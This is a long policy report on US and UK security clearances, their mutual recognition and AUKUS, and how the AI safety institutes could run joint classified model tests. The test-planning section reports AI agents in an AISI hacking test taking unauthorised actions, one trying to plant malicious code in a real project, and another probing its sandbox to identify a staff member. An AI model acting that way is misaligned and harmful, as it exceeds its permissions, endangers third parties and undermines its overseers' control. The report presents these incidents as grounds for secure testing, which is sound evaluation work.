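### Secret, Top Secret and the nuclear clearances

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) sets out the levels of investigation the government is now adopting. A "moderate" investigation supports access to CONFIDENTIAL and SECRET material, and a "high" one supports access to TOP SECRET and SCI.

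The Department of Energy grants its own clearances, called access authorizations, because the law protects nuclear weapons information separately from other secrets. They cover both classified matter and special nuclear material, such as plutonium. An L authorization requires the moderate investigation, and a Q authorization requires the high one. A CAISI scientist with a Top Secret clearance would normally still need an Energy Department authorization to read about weapon design. This matters most for tests of whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon.

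### The citizenship rule and its exception

Executive Order 12968 of 1995 restricts clearances to US citizens, so permanent residence is not enough. Britain has no equivalent general rule for DV.

Under the order's one exception, an agency with a compelling reason can give a non-citizen with special expertise access to classified information for a specific project. The person cannot see anything above the level that the United States is willing to release to their country, and investigators must be able to check the previous ten years of their life.

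For contractors, this exception is called a limited access authorization. It covers information only up to SECRET and excludes intelligence information. A Canadian virologist working for a CAISI contractor might therefore be allowed to read a SECRET report that the United States is willing to share with Canada, but she could not do the biologist's job in CAISI's advert. The exception is separate from any recognition of a Canadian clearance.

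### Who investigates and who decides

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Defense Department, carries out about 95% of federal background investigations, according to GAO. Most agencies then decide whether to clear their own employees, a step called adjudication. The Department of Commerce, NIST's parent department, presumably makes that decision for CAISI employees.

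About 80% of new federal workers start on a preliminary determination, before the final vetting decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*. The estimate is rough because only about half of agencies supplied data. The preliminary determination is based on a clean form, fingerprints and a few quick checks. It lets people start work but does not by itself give them access to secret documents. CAISI could therefore use this route to bring in a scientist for unclassified testing, but not for a post that needs classified intelligence from the first day.

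Automated record checks continue for as long as a person holds a clearance. This "continuous vetting" has almost entirely replaced the periodic reviews that Britain still uses. Investigators have to follow up some of the alerts these checks produce, and the number of follow-up cases waiting at DCSA rose from 9,000 to 27,000 between April and June 2026.

### How long a Top Secret clearance takes

The best public figures are in the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* from the Performance Accountability Council, the senior officials who lead vetting reform. The table shows average days for "High Risk" cases, which include Top Secret. The investigation times are from DCSA, and the times for the whole process are from agencies across the government.

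| Quarter | Investigation, fastest 90% | Investigation, all cases | Whole process, fastest 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | 157 | Not given | 220 |
| October to December 2025 | 108 | Not given | 205 |
| January to March 2026 | 90 | 108 | 148 |
| April to June 2026 | 67 | 82 | 146 (projected) |

The American fiscal year starts in October, so the second row is the first quarter of fiscal 2026. The Performance Accountability Council announced that Top Secret investigations were 50 days (32%) faster in that quarter than in the previous one, when they took 157 days. The rounded figures in the table give a fall of 49 days. The improvement covers only the investigation, not the 12 days of paperwork at the start or the decision, which took an average of 40 days in the earlier quarter.

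The whole process became only 15 days faster in the same quarter. Agencies were still finishing old cases, which raised the average, and a faster investigation does not affect the average until someone decides the case. The average fell by more in the following quarter, to 148 days, which was still about twice the council's goal of 75.

In its report for January to March, the Performance Accountability Council said that Top Secret investigations were taking 57 days "by the end of the quarter". Its next report gives 90 days for that quarter and 67 for the one after. The 57 days probably describe the last few weeks of March, and the 90 days the full three months, so comparing the 57 days with the 67 would wrongly suggest that investigations slowed down in the spring.

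DCSA had about 101,000 open cases at the end of March. By the end of June it had 121,000 according to the council's main report, or more than 152,000 according to its supplement. The council does not explain the difference, but it warns that the growing queue could lengthen investigations.

Contractors can wait much longer. ClearanceJobs, a trade news site, reports that an initial Top Secret clearance takes 243 days for people in the defence industry: 20 for the paperwork, 97 for the investigation and 126 for the decision. These figures are probably a better guide than the table for an expert from a private company. A faster investigation helps little if the file then waits four months for a decision.

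Candidates can avoid one delay by checking their forms carefully. DCSA and other investigating agencies rejected 2.9% of applications in the latest quarter, and these rejections took an average of 12.5 days to resolve.

None of these times can fairly be compared with UKSV's, which are net times from 2022. Candidates get more information in the United States, where they can now check online which stage their case has reached and how long that stage takes on average.

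### Doubts about the data

GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (July 2026) warned that more than 60% of selected data used to oversee clearances in fiscal 2024 was not reliable enough. The letter went to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which sets clearance policy and collects the data.

The figure comes from GAO's audit of December 2025. The auditors checked 305 statistics from seven agencies for one quarter and found 118 inaccurate and 73 incomplete. Among the waiting times, 36 of 42 were inaccurate. Most of those errors came from one mistake at DCSA. It was supposed to remove the slowest 10% of cases once and calculate every average from the rest, but it also removed the slowest 10% at each stage, which made the process look faster than it was. At one agency, for example, the first stage appeared to take 28 days when the correct average was 36.

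DCSA says it corrected the method from the start of fiscal 2025, so this mistake should not affect the table above. It does affect comparisons with 2020 to 2024, when waits were longer than the published figures, so the improvement since then may be larger than it looks. But GAO also found that initial Top Secret times had lengthened consistently from fiscal 2022 to 2025. The 157-day baseline came at the end of that period, so part of the 32% fall was a recovery.

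The published times also left out the 3 to 10 days that people typically spend filling in the application and the 2 to 5 days they need to correct any errors. ODNI planned to start counting this time in fiscal 2026. The Commerce Department was not among the seven agencies in the audit, so there is no independent check on how quickly it clears CAISI's staff.

### Moving a clearance between agencies

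ODNI's *Security Executive Agent Directive 7* (2018) requires American agencies to accept each other's investigations and clearance decisions. CAISI relies on this domestic reciprocity whenever it hires someone who already holds a clearance. The new agency has five business days to decide whether to accept the clearance. If the clearance qualifies, the agency may not ask for a new security questionnaire, start new checks or reconsider the old decision.

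The new agency does not have to accept a clearance automatically if:

- the last investigation is more than seven years old
- the clearance was interim, limited or for one occasion
- the previous agency granted it with an exception, such as a condition on the holder
- new information suggests that the person may no longer qualify
- an agency has denied, suspended or revoked it
- ODNI has approved extra requirements for the new agency
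- the person needs SCI or similar access and the law bars them from it, for example because they have served more than a year in prison.

A limited access authorization therefore does not automatically move with its holder. The seven-year limit is harder to apply now that continuous vetting has replaced periodic reviews, because many good employees will never have another full investigation. The 2018 text lets ODNI set a different limit, so a CAISI manager should ask which rule currently applies before promising a start date.

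The five days also exclude checks on whether someone is suitable for the job, the time another agency takes to send its records, and any polygraph (lie detector) test the new agency requires.

Reciprocity seems to work quickly inside the Defense Department. DCSA took an average of one day in late 2025, according to the Performance Accountability Council, and up to two days by mid-2026. There are no equivalent figures for the Department of Commerce, which says on its page *Investigative Reciprocity* that an employer "may accept" an earlier decision. This wording is weaker than the directive's "shall".

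Agencies have resisted reciprocity for decades. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) cites a 2004 Defense Department study that blamed "turf and trust". The directive has not solved the problem, according to *Security Clearance Reciprocity* by INSA, an association for the intelligence industry. INSA complains that the directive leaves too much to interpretation, and that some intelligence agencies turn down cleared people merely because a reinvestigation is under way. INSA's members would benefit from faster transfers, but government agencies report problems too. In a 2024 GAO survey, 22 of 31 agencies pointed to poor-quality or incomplete information, according to MeriTalk, a news site.

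### Borrowing people from other agencies

CAISI can also draw on cleared experts who stay with their own agencies, and Directive 7 is more generous for some of this work. For visits, coordination and exchanges of information, an agency must accept any active clearance, even if the investigation is old or the clearance carries an exception. This rule does not cover interim clearances, or people on loan or assigned to a task force.

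Suppose an Energy Department chemist had her last investigation eight years ago. If she comes to CAISI for a two-day meeting about a test, CAISI must accept her clearance. If she comes on loan for six months, the ordinary rules apply, and Commerce may refuse her clearance, or accept it and immediately start a new investigation. CAISI should therefore check the date of the last investigation before it arranges a loan.

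It is unclear which rule covers the TRAINS Taskforce, through which experts from other agencies join CAISI's evaluations. If its members keep their usual jobs and comment on results, their work looks like coordination. But the directive explicitly excludes "task force" assignments, so a long or full-time role probably falls under the ordinary rules.

The visits rule also applies when CAISI's cleared staff go to another agency to see its material. That agency must accept their clearances for the visit, but it still decides whether they have a need to know.

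### What CAISI has not made public

CAISI does not publish its headcount, but Transformer estimates that AISI has more than three times as many staff. If AISI has roughly 100, CAISI would have about 30 or fewer, though AISI's total may be higher. According to NIST's careers page, CAISI's Frontier Assessment team, which assesses leading models, is not hiring. NIST also offers arrangements for guest researchers and work with non-profit organisations through *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. These could add expertise, but not necessarily anyone with a clearance.

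There are no public figures for how many CAISI employees hold TS/SCI clearances, how many are waiting for one, or how many cleared people CAISI borrows. There is also no public account of a late clearance delaying a CAISI test.

People can normally read and discuss SCI only in specially approved rooms. CAISI's agreements with developers allow for testing in classified environments, but CAISI has not said whether it has its own approved rooms or uses those of other agencies. If it borrows them, a test may have to wait for a room even when every tester has the right clearance.

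## Having a clearance recognised in the other country

A British DV holder working in the United States can use that clearance to get access to particular classified material that the American government has agreed to share, and the same applies to an American with a Top Secret clearance working in Britain. This is recognition, and it does not give the holder a clearance from the host country. In a transfer, the host country would issue its own clearance because it trusted the foreign one. There is no known route for a transfer between the two countries in either direction.

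### What each holder gains

The clearest public statement of how the US treats British clearances is in a diplomatic note about defence equipment and technical data. In the note, the US State Department (2011) told the British embassy that employees with the appropriate British clearance "may be given access" to classified American defence articles, in line with a 1961 security agreement between the two governments. The word "may" leaves each decision to the Americans, and the State Department added that it did not intend the note to be binding under international law.

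A British biologist with DV could therefore read a TOP SECRET report in an American laboratory, provided that the United States had agreed to release it to Britain and her hosts wanted her to see it. She could not use her DV to apply for the biologist's job at CAISI, which requires US citizenship and a current American clearance. Even if she were also a US citizen, she would presumably still need a full American investigation.

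The note sets no limit on the classification level of the material. The limited access authorization, the American exception for foreign specialists, goes no higher than SECRET for contractors. Recognition is probably more useful than this authorization for a British government scientist.

The benefits to an American in Britain are harder to document. The 1961 agreement is between both governments, so an American with a Top Secret clearance can presumably see British material on similar terms. DV has no general citizenship rule, so an American who has lived in Britain long enough can also go through it herself, while a Briton cannot get a full American clearance without becoming a US citizen.

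### Are Five Eyes clearances interchangeable?

People who hold clearances often assume that the other country will recognise them. ClearanceJobs' *Australian Government Security Clearances for Five Eyes Alliance Reciprocity* claims that the five countries have "reciprocal agreements in place to accept each other's vetting processes", but it cites no agreement. It also says that the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council oversees these agreements. That council is a forum for the bodies that scrutinise intelligence agencies, so it seems an unlikely body to oversee rules on vetting.

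Lindy Kyzer, the director of content at ClearanceJobs.com, gave nearly the opposite answer in 2023. She wrote that no American policy turns a British Top Secret clearance into an equivalent American one, and that American clearance holders have no such right abroad either.

The two accounts are closer than they look. Allies recognise each other's clearances in the sense that they rely on each other's vetting when deciding who may see a document, whereas Kyzer rules out the transfer of a clearance. The popular claim is therefore partly right, but it is wrong if it means that a foreign clearance gives access automatically. Kyzer explains that the United States shares classified documents one at a time, and with countries rather than chosen individuals. If it has not released a document to Britain, a British general has no more right to see it than a British laboratory technician.

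Companies that have worked across the Atlantic for decades still have to translate between the British and American systems. Steve Carlier, the president of Rolls-Royce Submarines, told the House of Commons Defence Committee in October 2025 that his company works with the Americans through "statements of equivalence" and an agreed way of handling documents, both developed over many years. Harry Holt, who runs Babcock's nuclear business, wanted people's clearances to be as clear as the rules for documents. The MP Calvin Bailey, who had worked inside a Five Eyes organisation, objected that allies should by now use the same language for classified information. He may be right, but the companies would not need statements of equivalence if clearances were already interchangeable.

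### The 1961 agreement

The main text on recognition is the General Security Agreement of 14 April 1961, which the public cannot read. In March 2000 an MP asked the government to put a copy in the Commons library. The minister John Spellar replied that the agreement was itself classified, that both governments would have to agree to release it, and that Britain was discussing this with the Americans (Hansard, 2000). It is unclear how those discussions ended, and no published copy is known.

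The agreement's requirements therefore have to be inferred from later documents that cite it. The most relevant is a July 2002 treaty on detecting chemical and biological weapons, which the UK Government published as *Co-operation in Research and Development of Weapons Detection and Protection-Related Technologies* (2005). It requires each government to store, handle, send and safeguard the other's classified information according to the 1961 agreement and its Industrial Security Annex of 1984. Neither may pass the information to unauthorised people. Any detailed arrangement for a project must include its own rules for classified material, and the duty to protect that material continues after the treaty ends.

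The 2002 treaty does not mention clearances. The rules on whose vetting counts and how one government confirms it to the other must be in the 1961 agreement, its annex or some other unpublished arrangement. That is a large gap for a manager who wants to know how long confirmation should take or whether she can challenge a refusal.

Some of that gap may be unnecessary. The United States has a similar pair of documents with the Netherlands: a general agreement of 1960 and detailed procedures that the two defence ministries drew up to implement it. The Netherlands publishes the procedures as the *Security Implementing Arrangement for Operations* (1990). Britain very probably has an equivalent, because the British-American defence trade treaty, which the UK Government has published, refers to the 1961 agreement's "implementing arrangements". If the Dutch procedures can be public, it is hard to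 see why the British ones would need to stay entirely secret.

According to the UK Government's guidance on that trade treaty, *UK US Defense Trade Cooperation Treaty* (2020), British departments accredit their own sites under the 1961 agreement and oversee security there. A person with a recognised clearance therefore also needs an approved place to work.

### Who may pass the information on

A disclosure policy published in the US State Department's diplomatic papers for 1950 required Britain and the United States to get each other's consent before giving a third country information that came from the other or that both had produced. Each could share its own information with anyone, and Britain had some extra freedom to deal with Commonwealth countries. The 2002 treaty still requires each side to get the other's authorisation before passing information on.

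What the biologist learns from an American report stays under American control after she flies home. Australia's membership of the Five Eyes does not by itself allow her to pass it to an Australian colleague. If AISI and CAISI write a secret report together, each will probably need the other's consent before showing it to anyone else.

Information about nuclear weapons is shared under a separate agreement, the Mutual Defence Agreement of 1958, which the two governments amended in 2024. In the amended text, reproduced by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, sharing depends on a decision by the country where the information originated. Recognition of the biologist's DV under the 1961 agreement would not by itself let her read about warhead design.

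The detailed limits on what American officials may release to each country are not public, so a British tester cannot look up whether she may see a category of material, such as intelligence on a foreign nerve agent programme, and has to ask about each document.

### A British check that Americans do accept

In its 2011 note, the State Department formally recognised one British check, the BPSS, as meeting a screening requirement in the American arms export rules. The BPSS is the ordinary pre-employment check and the most basic of the British checks. The two governments had been discussing employees who hold dual nationality or come from a third country.

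This could help an Indian engineer at AISI if a project used American technical data that was export-controlled but unclassified. It would not give him access to classified material, which the note covers separately. He would need a proper clearance for that.

In 2011, the State Department also described the BPSS as allowing access to British SECRET assets. Current British guidance is stricter and requires SC for regular access to SECRET. An American official relying on the 2011 description could easily overestimate what a BPSS check allows today, so a British sponsor should state the person's clearance level and what it permits.

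### Arranging a visit

Suppose AISI wants to send the biologist to an American government laboratory for a week to discuss a secret assessment of a virus. The table lists the decisions someone has to make before she can read the assessment. The list is a reconstruction from the treaty texts, Australia's published procedure and the ordinary rules on access, so AISI's security adviser should check the current forms and deadlines.

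| Step | Who decides | How it can fail although her DV is valid |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming the clearance | Her own government | The record is out of date, or her DV carries a restriction |
| Approving the visit | Both governments | The request names the wrong site, dates or subject, or arrives too late |
| Need to know | The host | The host thinks she can do her task without the document |
| Release marking | The agency that owns the document | The label excludes her nationality |
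| Special access | Whoever controls the compartment | Nobody has admitted her to that subject |
| Place of work | The host site | No approved room is free |

The biologist's government has to confirm her clearance. Australia's vetting agency, AGSVA, for example, requires a visitor's national security authority to confirm the clearance before anyone submits a request to recognise it. Only registered sponsors can use the British tool for looking up clearances, so an American host presumably cannot check for itself. If the biologist has just moved from Dstl to AISI and the paperwork for her new sponsor is incomplete, her government may be unable to confirm a clearance that she believes she holds.

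The 2002 treaty also requires a written arrangement before each short visit, and a separate one for using the other side's facilities. Most AI testing will fall outside that treaty, but a similar rule may well apply to other secret visits. A team that learns of a model only a week or so before its release may therefore not be able to send someone new in time.

Even after the visit is approved, her hosts still have to decide what she may read, based on her need to know. They can judge this more easily if her request lists, for example, three documents and the task they support than if it says only "discussion of biological risks".

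### Release markings in practice

Release markings are the most likely obstacle for AISI, because not all its staff have British passports. Even if the Americans accept Britain's confirmation of a Canadian colleague's DV, that colleague cannot read a document released only to Britain and the United States. AISI could discover such problems weeks ahead by sending the Americans each visitor's nationality along with their clearance level.

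The remedy is to ask the originating agency for a different label or a version without the most sensitive passages. Australia's published rules allow this for AUSTEO, a label that limits material to Australian citizens. If there is a business need, the originating agency can reconsider the label case by case, or remove enough from the text for a foreigner to read it. Nobody else may release the edited version without that agency's agreement. American and British agencies can presumably do much the same with NOFORN and UK EYES ONLY, though testers in either country will probably wait more than a day for an answer.

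Editing the document can also defeat the purpose of the visit. If the agency removes the paragraph that explains which production step worries it, the Canadian can read the document but can't use it to judge a model's answer. It would then be better to send the British biologist and let the Canadian work on something else.

Admission to a British codeword probably does not count as admission to an American compartment on the same subject unless the two governments have agreed that it does. AISI should therefore ask by name for any compartment the work requires, because the host cannot tell from a general confirmation of the biologist's DV which subjects she already knows about.

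### Secondments

On a longer stay, she also risks losing her own clearance. The engineering company Mott MacDonald raised this problem in evidence on AUKUS, the defence pact between Australia, Britain and the United States. Beyond the Vote's *8th Report* (2026), a summary of the Defence Committee's findings, says the company complained that experts who lose their clearance abroad have to apply again. Reapplying is costly for the employer and keeps the expert from being professionally useful on return.

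In Britain, a clearance belongs to the sponsor, who must tell UKSV when the holder no longer needs it. If AISI lends a biologist to CAISI for a year and treats her as having left, it could have to put her through DV again. AISI should remain her sponsor, record that she still needs the clearance and check that no review falls due while she is overseas.

How an American comes to AISI could matter even more. If she comes on loan from a US agency that keeps her clearance active, Britain may be able to recognise it for the project, and she might see British secrets within weeks of arriving. If she resigns and joins AISI as an employee, she will probably lose the American clearance, because no US agency will need her to have it. She would then need British vetting, and it might be years before AISI would sponsor her, because its November advert requires candidates to have lived in Britain for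 five of the past ten years. AISI should consider this before it persuades a cleared American to change employers.

### Australia's procedure

Australia is a useful comparison because it publishes a route for recognising and transferring foreign clearances, though the process is far from automatic.

Australian clearances are normally for citizens only. An employer that wants to use a foreign specialist must first apply for a waiver and show an exceptional business reason or a significant national interest. In the application, the employer explains the person's role, why it prefers this candidate and what the security risks are, and provides evidence of the person's education and work history. The head of the sponsoring government body, or its chief security officer, must approve the waiver. A defence company cannot accept the risk on the government's behalf, so its application goes through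 the Department of Defence.

AGSVA contacts the agency that issued the foreign clearance only after the waiver. If that agency confirms the clearance, AGSVA updates the person's record and can recognise the clearance or transfer it into an Australian one. This route is open to people with a current clearance from a Five Eyes country. According to AGSVA's guidance, the waiver does not guarantee the outcome, because AGSVA still decides whether the person is suitable.

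Because of the order of these steps, a sponsor might spend weeks on a risk assessment and then learn that the foreign clearance has lapsed. It would be sensible to ask the candidate's current employer about the clearance before starting the form.

The waiver also applies only to the job for which the sponsor obtained it. If the specialist moves to another post, the sponsor has to submit a review with a new risk assessment. For example, a British virologist whose DV Australia had recognised for one project could not join another without that review. The sponsor must also review every waiver each year.

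Only defence visits have a shorter route. AGSVA can recognise a visitor's clearance for up to 12 months if they come from a country that has an information security agreement with Australia. These countries are a wider group than the Five Eyes. Australian defence staff can ask for the same treatment abroad. AGSVA does not say how long either route takes.

Australia can recognise a clearance from another Five Eyes country, but the sponsor needs an exceptional reason, a senior signature and a check with the issuing agency. This disproves both the popular claim that Five Eyes clearances are fully interchangeable and the opposite one, which the American position might suggest, that allies never transfer clearances.

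Britain would gain a good deal from publishing similar guidance, even if it kept the criteria for refusal secret. AISI recruits worldwide, and a cleared Australian or American considering joining has no obvious way to find out how far Britain will recognise their existing clearance. The Australian guidance covers this question in a couple of pages.

### Has AUKUS changed recognition?

By June 2026 the AUKUS governments had made defence trade easier, but there was no public sign of a general right to have a clearance recognised. Pillar 1 of the pact covers nuclear-powered submarines, and Pillar 2 covers advanced military technologies, including AI.

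The main practical change so far concerns export controls, the rules on sending military equipment and technical data abroad. In 2024 the AUKUS partners exempted companies from many of the licences they had needed. The Australian Department of Defence's *Utilising licence free environment to support projects under AUKUS* (2026) describes letters of 18 February 2026 in which American and Australian officials agreed to use these exemptions as much as possible. The exemptions let a company send a component without applying for permission, but an engineer must still have a clearance and a need to see the classified drawings.

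People are still asking for recognition. Baird Maritime's *An AUKUS visa could ease submarine skills shortages*, a February 2026 opinion piece by two partners in a staff-mobility firm, lists mutual recognition of clearances among the things AUKUS workers should have. The partners' firm would benefit from easier movement, but the Defence Committee reached a similar view and in April asked the government to produce a plan within six months for "mutual recognition or continuity" of clearances for AUKUS work.

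"Continuity" is more modest than mutual recognition. It could mean only that a British engineer keeps her British clearance while she works in Adelaide, which would address Mott MacDonald's complaint without requiring Australia to accept anything new. Britain could presumably do much of this alone. Mutual recognition needs all three governments to agree, and the American citizenship rule limits how far it could go.

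When an MP asked in May what progress the government had made, Dan Jarvis replied on 8 June that Britain was committed to "full steam ahead" on AUKUS. He noted the committee's recommendation and promised a full response, but reported no progress on clearances, according to Parallel Parliament's *AUKUS* (2026). The response came out on 9 July as the Defence Committee's *1st Special Report* (2026). The government's position may have changed since June, so a sponsor with AUKUS work should check that report first for any commitment.

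Britain and the United States may not have a pressing problem to solve. Carlier told the committee that the system was not a particular difficulty for Rolls-Royce at the present scale, but would become one as more people moved. Holt called the differences an "irritant". At a UK parliamentary hearing in November 2025, Bailey suggested that the barriers to sharing information were greater between Britain and Australia than between Britain and the United States.

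A submarine builder's smooth experience is a poor guide to how quickly a civilian institute can get a visitor approved. Such companies have had decades to build relationships with American officials, while AISI has existed only since 2023. At the same hearing Sir Stephen Lovegrove, the prime minister's special representative on AUKUS, worried about smaller firms, which find it difficult and expensive to get cleared staff and secure communications. AISI and CAISI are also small and new, though as parts of government they can ask larger departments for help.

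A future AUKUS deal would probably not cover the institutes. The committee's recommendation is limited to AUKUS-related work, and neither AISI nor CAISI belongs to a defence ministry. If the defence ministries ran a Pillar 2 project on AI and brought in AISI's experts, the experts might benefit from the deal, but only for that project. For its ordinary work with CAISI, AISI would still depend on the 1961 agreement and on American officials' decisions about each person and document.

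## Setting up a joint test of a model

AISI and CAISI have published three joint tests of AI models, two in late 2024 and one in July 2026. The published results contain no classified material. There is no public record of a joint test that used secret information or depended on either country recognising the other's clearances. The two governments may have run such tests without announcing them.

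### The joint tests so far

The institutes became partners in April 2024 by signing a memorandum. According to the AI Security Institute's blog, they agreed to test models together, share research and access to models, and help experts move between the institutes. Clearances affect the movement of experts most, and there are no known figures for how many have moved.

The first joint test was of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. The two institutes tested the model before its release and published the results on 19 November. The technical report is by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), because CAISI was then the US AI Safety Institute. The tests covered biology, hacking, software development and the model's safeguards.

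The institutes worked in parallel more than jointly. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) reports that they ran "separate but complementary tests", and it mentions only American results for biology. AISI may not have tested that model's biology skills, or it may have withheld its results because they were sensitive. In the biology tests, the model had access to software for analysing biological data. *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, a commentary by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, describes "significant shortcomings" in the results for both biology and safeguards.

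The two institutes published their second joint test, of OpenAI's o1, on 18 December 2024. The test covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). For software and AI development, AISI ran o1 as an agent, meaning the model carried out tasks by itself over several steps.

In 2025 both institutes were working with Anthropic and OpenAI. AISI described its continuing work with the two companies in a blog post that September, and CAISI had held agreements with both since August 2024. According to Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic said that government researchers had received its models at several stages of development, along with non-public versions and internal security information. It changed some of its defences because of what they found. Much of this material is confidential to the developer,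 so the institutes need its permission to share the material with each other, whatever clearances their staff hold.

The third test is the best guide to how fast the institutes can work together. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The institutes published UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week later. They measured only its hacking ability, in two ways:

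- ExploitBench is a set of 41 tasks in which a model tries to turn a flaw in part of the Chrome browser into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, another Chinese model. It never managed to run its own code on the target, which the most capable models did in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.
- The other test was a simulated company network with a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts.

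Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of attack. The results are preliminary because Moonshot's hosting limited which tests the institutes could run, and because the model's overall score is based only on ExploitBench. The simulated network also had no defenders.

The published assessment does not mention clearances or classified material. One week is less than a tenth of the 95-day target for DV, so a joint test can be quick when the questions are unclassified and the staff and software are ready.

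### Access and politics in 2026

Before signing its May agreements, which allow classified testing, CAISI renegotiated its earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. There is no public sign that any of these agreements gives AISI a part in classified tests, so a classified joint test would presumably need separate permission from the developer.

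In June administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while they put an executive order into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. They also told it to take down its announcement of the May agreements. CAISI carried on testing in private, and its Kimi K3 assessment still came out the following month. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, which CAISI also assessed publicly, are both Chinese, so the officials may have objected mainly to public reports on American models.

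The White House said on 3 August that it had finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The administration later refused to give key documents to a non-profit group that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Unless the Americans share the framework privately, a British team cannot know which American rules a joint test would have to follow.

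AISI then had trouble getting access to models at all. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting AISI test it first. This was the first time the company had left AISI out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. Stan (2026) quotes the reason as "because they're American companies" in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

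The administration dropped this request within weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) dates the first press report to 11 October. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the next day that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan was "very confident" that access would continue, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

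It is also becoming less clear who on the American side can agree to a joint test. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. AISI may therefore need the White House's agreement as well as CAISI's.

### Planning a test

Neither institute has published a procedure for joint tests. The steps below are reconstructed from their past tests and the rules on secret material, and are applied to an invented case.

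Suppose a developer offers both institutes a model three weeks before its release. The institutes want to know whether the model could help a biology graduate overcome the practical difficulties that usually stop people from making a chemical or biological weapon. AISI can spare six people, including two with DV clearance, and CAISI can spare four, including two with TS/SCI clearance.

The institutes should first agree on a question that a test can answer, such as "How many of these 200 practical questions does the model answer well enough to help a graduate who is stuck?" The question "Is this model dangerous?" is too vague. They should also decide in advance what score would worry them, or each government can interpret the result to suit itself.

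Next, the institutes need to know the developer's terms, including how long they will have the model, whether its safeguards will be on or off, whether they may show each other the results, and where the model will run. If it runs on the developer's computers, the developer can probably record every question, so the institutes can't ask secret ones. Secret questions require a copy of the model on a classified machine. Many developers will be reluctant to provide a copy because the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, are among their most valuable property.

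The team can then sort the questions and the expected results by sensitivity. Results need separate treatment because they can be more sensitive than the questions. Two hundred textbook questions may be harmless, but a list of the ones the model answers best would show an attacker what to use the model for. The institutes also have to agree on how their classification labels correspond.

Once the material is sorted, a security adviser on each side can list who may see each part. The two sides should exchange these lists before the developer's three weeks begin, so they have time to fix any problem with a release marking.

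The choice of computers matters more now that models can act on their own. During an AISI hacking test, AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to Ticong. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real software project. AISI had deliberately left internet access on. In a separate experiment, an agent inside a sealed-off part of AISI's research platform worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its staff. A machine for secret testing should therefore have no outside connection and hold only the files the test needs.

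Before the main run, both institutes should put the same 20 questions to the model and compare the answers, because small differences in settings can change the results a good deal. AISI has found that raising an agent's computing limit changes its measured ability, so two teams with different limits could disagree about the same model.

The report can be released only if both governments, the developer and the owner of any secret information in it agree. The institutes should write the open findings as a separate document, because an argument over one secret paragraph could otherwise delay everything else until after the model's release.

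### Four ways to run it

In a **fully unclassified** test, all ten people can take part. They write the 200 questions from published science, run them and mark each other's work. Neither government has to recognise a clearance, and once the software is ready they might finish in a week or two. Each side can repeat any question and challenge any mark. But the markers can judge the answers only against public information. If one government secretly knows which difficulty is holding back a hostile group, the team can't give that difficulty extra weight.

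**Shared questions with separate secret grading.** The ten run the same open questions and share the answers. AISI's two DV holders then check the answers against British intelligence, and CAISI's two cleared staff check them against American intelligence. Nobody has to travel. If the graders already hold their clearances, this might add only a few days.

However, neither side can check the other's secret marks. Suppose AISI's graders flag 12 of the 200 answers as worrying and CAISI's flag 30. The Americans may have different intelligence, or they may be stricter. To find out, both pairs can also mark all 200 answers using an open guide. If their open marks match closely, different intelligence is the more likely explanation. CAISI may still need permission from the intelligence's owner before it can tell AISI even that its graders flagged 30.

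One option is a small cleared group, in which the four cleared people meet at one site and read the same secret documents. They can challenge each other's evidence directly, so this arrangement gives the best check on a secret judgement. It is also the easiest to delay, because it depends on recognised clearances, visit approvals and release markings. If a marking excluded one of AISI's two DV holders, AISI would have only one reader.

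Three weeks is probably too little time to arrange this from scratch. Anyone who still needed DV would miss the deadline by more than two months, even if the case met the 95-day target. A permanent group would be much better, with the visits, labels and rooms arranged before any developer offers a model. The group must also include someone who can run the software, which is hard to ensure when its four members are chosen mainly for their clearances.

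In separate national tests, each institute writes its own questions, uses its own staff and computers, and sends the other a short conclusion. Recognition of clearances causes no delay, but the institutes do much of the work twice and the developer has to support two tests. Each side also mostly has to trust the other's result. AISI might report "limited help" and CAISI "some help" without knowing whether they disagree. Agreeing on a scale and both marking a few harmless practice questions beforehand would reduce this problem. An advantage of separate tests is that a badly written question cannot mislead both institutes. The 2024 test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was somewhat like this, except that the institutes also published their methods.

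The table compares the arrangements for the invented case. The staffing follows from the assumptions above, and the delays are judgements.

| Arrangement | Staff | Main cause of delay | What each side can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully unclassified | All 10 | The developer's terms | Every question, answer and mark |
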